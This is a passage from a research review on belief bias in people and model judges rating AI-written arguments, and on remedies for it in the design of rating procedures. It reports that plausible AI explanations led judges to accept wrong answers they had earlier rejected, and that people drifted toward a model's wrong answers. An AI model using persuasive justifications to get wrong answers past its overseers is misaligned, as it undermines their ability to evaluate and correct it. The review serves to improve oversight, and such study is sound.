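Explanations made judges accept more answers, both correct and wrong. The response criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 standard deviations, while d' rose by less than 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Fewer mistakes on correct answers nearly offset the extra mistakes on wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the change.

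The judges also weren't very good at telling right answers from wrong ones without an explanation, with average acceptance rates that give a d' of only about 0.5. But explanations affected their judgments on easier questions too. On a separate set of 70 questions, which the judges could answer correctly themselves 93 per cent of the time, persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent.

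Plausible explanations also led model judges to accept wrong answers they had earlier rated "definitely incorrect". This happened between 36 and 39 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the answer came with generic text that gave it no specific support.

The generic text made judges slightly stricter on average, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. So the judges were responding to whether the text supported the answer, not just to its presence. Persuasion techniques added nothing on average to the effect of a plain justification.

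The effect of explanations varied among judges. When they saw explanations, the eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often. Four of the six proprietary models rejected them between 4 and 13 points less often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them more often. Discriminability rose for about half of the judges and fell for the rest, so the near-zero average change could hide real effects in both directions. As with people, the shift in criterion could mean either that judges required less evidence or that explanations made right and wrong answers look better by the same amount.

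### How the predictions have fared

The prediction that false approvals will cluster on expected conclusions has the best support, but that support comes from models. If Qwen2.5 were given equal numbers of each kind of argument and answered immediately, 94 per cent of its false approvals would be for believable conclusions. The figure would be 76 per cent for Qwen3, and it is 84 per cent for the second 1983 experiment. Recchia and colleagues' participants agreed with more than half of the model's wrong answers in the end, but this reflects their trust in the model more than any opinion about the conclusions.

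As predicted, the same two Qwen models also rejected valid arguments more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. When they answered immediately, both rejected 39 per cent of these arguments, compared with 3 per cent or less of valid arguments for believable conclusions. The students in the second 1983 experiment rejected almost the same share of valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. No study has measured whether people who rate AI-written arguments do the same, but the research on everyday arguments makes it likely.

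None of these studies put human raters under time pressure, which should reduce accuracy most where logic and belief conflict. Comparing models' immediate answers with their answers after written reasoning is a rough substitute for such a test. For Qwen3, written reasoning raised accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions from 61 to 93 per cent, and hardly changed it on valid arguments with believable ones. That fits the prediction, but extra time is not always enough for people. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had 20 minutes for each question and became more confident in wrong answers.

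The evidence on ability is weaker and partly goes against the prediction that better reasoners make fewer mistakes overall and have their largest advantage on unexpected conclusions. The correlation of .15 with syllogism scores fits the first part of that prediction, but Recchia and colleagues didn't separate expected answers from unexpected ones. Qwen3 was better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and Deans-Browne and Singmann found the same tendency in people in one analysis. If raters show this tendency too, hiring better reasoners won't necessarily produce the larger advantage on unexpected conclusions that the student data suggest.

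Outside laboratory work on syllogisms, no one has tested the prediction that belief will matter less when raters compare two arguments for the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues' average result is consistent with the bias mostly canceling out in such comparisons, but their judges rated one answer at a time, and the explanations differed more in style than in the quality of their reasoning. A proper test would show raters a sound and a flawed argument for the same answer and check whether they pick the sound one less often when they already believe the answer.

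## What reduces belief bias

A remedy for belief bias can make people better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it can just make them more likely to reject believable conclusions. Either way, they accept fewer invalid arguments, but in the second case they also reject more valid ones. Acceptance rates for invalid arguments alone can't distinguish the two effects.

*Debiasing Reasoning* (Crane, 2015) tested feedback, fuller instructions and training with diagrams as remedies for belief bias. The experiments used signal detection theory to measure discriminability (how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones) separately from response bias (their tendency to call arguments valid). None of the remedies improved discriminability.

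### Instructions that stress logical necessity

If people accept believable conclusions because they think "follows" means "could be true", explaining the strict meaning should help. In 1992, Newstead and colleagues tried this by stressing that a conclusion has to be necessary and that people should reject it unless they were absolutely sure. In 1994, *Debiasing by instruction* reported an experiment that used exactly the same instructions again.

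Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, compare results for believable conclusions. With the fuller instructions, people in the 1992 experiment correctly rejected 83 per cent of invalid arguments and accepted 75 per cent of valid ones. In the 1994 repeat, the figures were 56 and 81 per cent. In the first 1983 experiment they were 8 and 92 per cent, but that comparison overstates the effect of the instructions, because the 1992 control group rejected half of the invalid arguments without them.

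Macchi and colleagues also suspect that the warning to be "absolutely sure" made people reject more arguments of every kind. This is consistent with a 2014 replication by Heit and Rotello in which, according to Crane, the fuller instructions shifted the response criterion but did not change discriminability. Crane then tested the same instructions on 96 people to see whether they helped only those who were more able or more reflective. The instructions changed neither accuracy nor the criterion, regardless of people's ability or thinking style, and people who received them were less confident.

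In the third experiment of *Debiasing by instruction*, elaborated instructions significantly reduced the effect of belief, although they did not specifically mention logical necessity. Instructions may therefore work by making people take more care rather than by correcting what they think "necessarily" means.

Adding the word "necessarily" to the question had a much larger effect in a study by Macchi and colleagues. They asked Italian students whether "all roses are flowers" follows from the premises that all flowers fade and all roses fade. Only 4 per cent of students with no training in logic correctly said that it doesn't. When another untrained group was asked whether the conclusion *necessarily* follows, 66 per cent got it right. Among students who had taken a 64-hour logic course, the figures were 10 and 77 per cent. The course made little difference under the original wording, so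 many students probably misunderstood the question.

But the students who saw the new wording judged only this one invalid argument, so anyone who took "necessarily" as a hint to say no would have looked like a good reasoner. Evans and colleagues had also used the word in 1983 and still found a large bias. Crane, like Macchi and colleagues, tested people straight after the instructions, so neither set of results shows whether a benefit would last through a week of rating.

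### Premises before the conclusion

Someone who reads the premises without knowing where they lead has less opportunity to let belief guide the reading. Lambell and colleagues found that this order improved reasoning but did not reduce the effect of belief. The percentages of arguments that students accepted show where the improvement came from:

| What students saw first | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
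|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 59 | 50 | 63 | 23 |
| Premises | 89 | 69 | 78 | 35 |

Students who saw a believable conclusion first couldn't tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Converted to d', a measure of this ability, their score was about −0.1, compared with 0.45 for students who saw the premises first. When the conclusion was unbelievable, seeing the premises first raised d' less, from 0.74 to 0.88. These figures are pooled across the 40 students in each group, so the difference between the two improvements could easily be due to chance.

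Seeing the premises first also made students accept more arguments of every kind, including invalid ones for believable conclusions. If half of all arguments were valid, then of the arguments for believable conclusions that students accepted, 53 per cent would be valid with the premises first and 48 per cent with the conclusion first, so acceptance would be a poor guide to validity in either case.

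Most belief-bias experiments already put the premises first, so using that order is less a remedy than a way to avoid making things worse. Students who saw the conclusion first reasoned less well and took longer after the whole problem had appeared (19.4 seconds compared with 15.6). Each student saw only one order, so the experiment can't show whether practice with premises-first arguments carries over to conclusion-first ones.

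### Training and feedback

People may know that their first answer is unreliable but have no method for finding a better one. Feedback shows them when they are wrong, while training is supposed to teach them that method.

Crane tested feedback on 48 undergraduates, who judged 16 syllogisms in each of five sessions over two weeks. Half of them saw "correct" or "incorrect" after every answer in the middle three sessions. This group accepted fewer invalid arguments as the sessions went on, but only because they became stricter about believable conclusions. They didn't get better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. In the last session, which had no feedback, the groups didn't differ reliably in accuracy or in how readily they accepted conclusions. Feedback also made no difference on a new task with "if" statements.

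Prowse-Turner and Thompson reported in 2009 that people judged syllogisms more accurately after learning to draw them as overlapping circles, but their materials did not include conclusions whose believability conflicted with their validity. Crane used conclusions that did have this conflict, and analysed the answers of 190 people. Those in the training group worked through four practice syllogisms with explanations and diagrams before the main test. Training lowered accuracy on some kinds of problem and improved it on none. Four examples may be enough to disrupt someone's usual method but too few to teach them a new one.

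Short explanations have worked better on reasoning problems other than syllogisms. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, tested 147 native French speakers and gave 70 of them training. Participants worked on base-rate problems, arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, and problems that tested the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

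For each type of problem, the training group solved three examples and read an explanation after each. In one arithmetic example, a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together, and the banana costs $1 more than the apple. The apple costs 20 cents. Many people think it costs 40 cents, but then the banana would cost $1.40 and the total would be $1.80.

Immediately after training, most people's first answers to the problems were correct, even though they gave them under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots. They seem to have learned to answer correctly from the start rather than to correct a wrong first answer.

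The explanations covered both the tempting answer and the right one, which may be important. Crane describes a 2003 experiment by Moutier and Houdé on the conjunction fallacy in which explaining the logic helped little. People improved when the experimenter also explained why their first answer was misleading and had them repeat the explanation.

It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to belief bias. The base-rate problems are the most similar to belief-bias problems, because they pit a stereotype against a statistic. But the larger group was always the right answer, so a person who had learned only to pick the larger number would get every problem right. No equally simple rule works for syllogisms. Ghasemi and colleagues gave students logic lessons, which did reduce mistakes when the students judged whether "if" arguments were valid. The researchers also cite earlier training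 whose benefits lasted for months or carried over to real-world situations, though much of that work concerned other biases.

*Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports two studies in which people learned about the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a more reliable guide than small ones. They then judged everyday arguments whose conclusions agreed with their beliefs, conflicted with them or did neither. After training, belief bias disappeared when people justified their judgment of an argument's strength in writing, but not when they used a rating scale. Someone who can explain what is wrong with an argument might therefore still rate it too highly.

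### More time and incentives

Time limits can increase belief bias on syllogisms, but more time may not help people who already have enough. In Crane's experiment on instructions, people who scored higher on an ability test were more accurate overall and spent longer on believable conclusions, but Crane reports that the extra time did not improve their accuracy.

Hard-to-read text is one way to slow people down. According to Crane, in 2015 Meyer and colleagues reviewed 16 attempts to improve reasoning with hard-to-read fonts and found that the only consistent effect was slower answers. Trippas and colleagues found that a hard-to-read font made people worse at judging syllogisms.

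Paying people for correct answers should help if they make mistakes because they aren't trying, but Arkes argued in a 1991 review, cited by Crane, that incentives don't help with errors that come from automatic associations, including belief bias. People don't notice these associations, so they don't know what to correct, and they readily justify whatever answer they have given. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff and colleagues, people stayed very confident in wrong answers even with money at stake. Incentives have sometimes made performance worse on base-rate problems.

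None of those incentive results come from studies of syllogisms. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in wrong AI-written answers even with 20 minutes of research and $15 for each correct answer. Incentives may still be worth using for a different problem, raters who would otherwise click through without reading.

### The case for the opposite answer

People's beliefs bring one answer to mind, so asking them to consider the opposite should bring up the other. Crane reports that in 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston found this more effective than telling people to be unbiased. Other researchers have used similar methods to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable after it has happened.

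The evidence from syllogisms is more limited. In a 2007 study by Macpherson and Stanovich, people did somewhat better after being warned about the bias and advised to consider the opposite. Most of the improvement was among the quarter of participants with the lowest cognitive ability. The analysis didn't separate discriminability from the criterion, so these participants may just have started rejecting believable conclusions more often.

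Considering the opposite is useful when a person supposes that the argument is invalid and looks for a counterexample, rather than arguing against the conclusion. For example, given the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers, a person who tries to argue that roses are *not* flowers will fail, and may then trust the bad argument more.

Raters can be given the opposing case instead of having to come up with it themselves. Debates between two copies of a model made people more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read arguments for both answers, but participants as a whole still moved towards the model's wrong answers. Neither experiment tested whether two-sided arguments help people notice invalid reasoning for a conclusion they believe.

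### Procedures for rating AI-written arguments

These findings suggest several ways to organise rating, though the evidence for most of them comes from students judging short arguments:

| Procedure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check the steps before seeing the conclusion | Extrapolated from students judging syllogisms | Raters can't use what they know about the conclusion |
| Compare two arguments for the same conclusion | Extrapolated from students choosing the valid syllogism | Both arguments may be bad |
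| Replace familiar terms with neutral ones | Extrapolated from syllogisms with neutral or nonsense content | Raters can't check the facts |
| Score the reasoning and the answer separately | Extrapolated from training studies on everyday arguments | Raters need more time |
| Show arguments for both answers | Tested on people reading AI-written arguments, but not on their ability to spot invalid ones | Twice as much to read |
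| Pay for correct answers | Tested on people checking GPT-4's answers | Money, with no clear benefit |

In the study by Lambell and colleagues, students saw the conclusion no more than three seconds after the premises, and everything then stayed on the screen. A rater who had to mark every step before seeing the final answer would have much less opportunity to work backwards from it than these students had. But raters can often guess the answer from the question. A long argument also has many intermediate conclusions, and a rater may accept a bad step because its result sounds right.

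Belief should matter less when raters compare two arguments for the same conclusion, and the experiments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* suggest that this works best when raters can see both arguments at once. Developers should therefore probably line up the corresponding steps of the two arguments instead of showing one long answer after the other. The preferred argument may still be invalid, and a reward model can't learn from these comparisons which conclusions are correct, so they can only be part of the training data.

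Rewording an argument in neutral terms would remove the influence of belief, but the argument would still be hard to judge. Quayle and Ball's students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 22 percentage points when the conclusion was neutral, 7 points when it was believable and 31 points when it was unbelievable. If raters are like these students, neutral wording would help them judge arguments with believable conclusions and make them slightly worse at judging those with unbelievable ones. They would still accept many invalid arguments. The method also suits only arguments that depend on their form. Nobody can check whether a drug trial supports a treatment if the names of the drug and the disease are replaced with nonsense words.

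Separate scores let raters record their agreement with the answer, which might keep it from influencing the reasoning score. But the training studies on everyday arguments suggest that belief will still affect a numerical score. It would be safer to make raters justify the reasoning score in writing, for example by naming the first step that doesn't follow. Developers should also check how often the two scores differ. If correct answers almost always get high reasoning scores and wrong answers low ones, either the model rarely reasons badly towards a correct answer or the raters are basing both scores on the answer.

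### Good arguments lost

Stricter judgment pays off only if there are enough bad arguments to catch. The acceptance rates for believable conclusions in the second 1983 experiment and in the two experiments with fuller instructions give a rough idea of the trade-off. Here are the mistakes raters would make in 100 arguments for expected conclusions if they judged as those participants did:

| | Half of the arguments valid | 90 per cent valid |
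|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, 1983 | 40 | 19 |
| Fuller instructions, 1994 | 32 | 22 |
| Fuller instructions, 1992 | 21 | 24 |

The participants came from different experiments, so the instructions may not account for all of the difference. But any remedy that made people this much stricter would produce the same pattern. When half of the arguments are valid, the strictest raters make about half as many mistakes as the most lenient. When 90 out of 100 are valid, the strictest raters make more mistakes than the most lenient, because they reject 22 or 23 of the valid arguments and still accept two of the ten invalid ones.

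A developer might still prefer the stricter raters. If 90 per cent of the arguments are valid, about 98 per cent of those the stricter raters approve would be valid, compared with 92 per cent for the lenient raters. That could justify the extra rejections if the developer plans to train another model on the approved arguments. But if rejected arguments count against the model that produced them, the stricter raters would penalise a lot of good reasoning.

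Another drawback of hiding the conclusion or replacing the terms is that raters can no longer use what they know. An expert may notice a mistake only because the result is impossible. One compromise is to have raters score the steps first, then show them the conclusion and let them revise the score, keeping both versions. If rechecking is optional, raters will probably do it mostly when the conclusion surprises them, which would bring back the uneven scrutiny the procedure was meant to prevent. The developer would have to require raters to recheck arguments for expected conclusions at the same rate.
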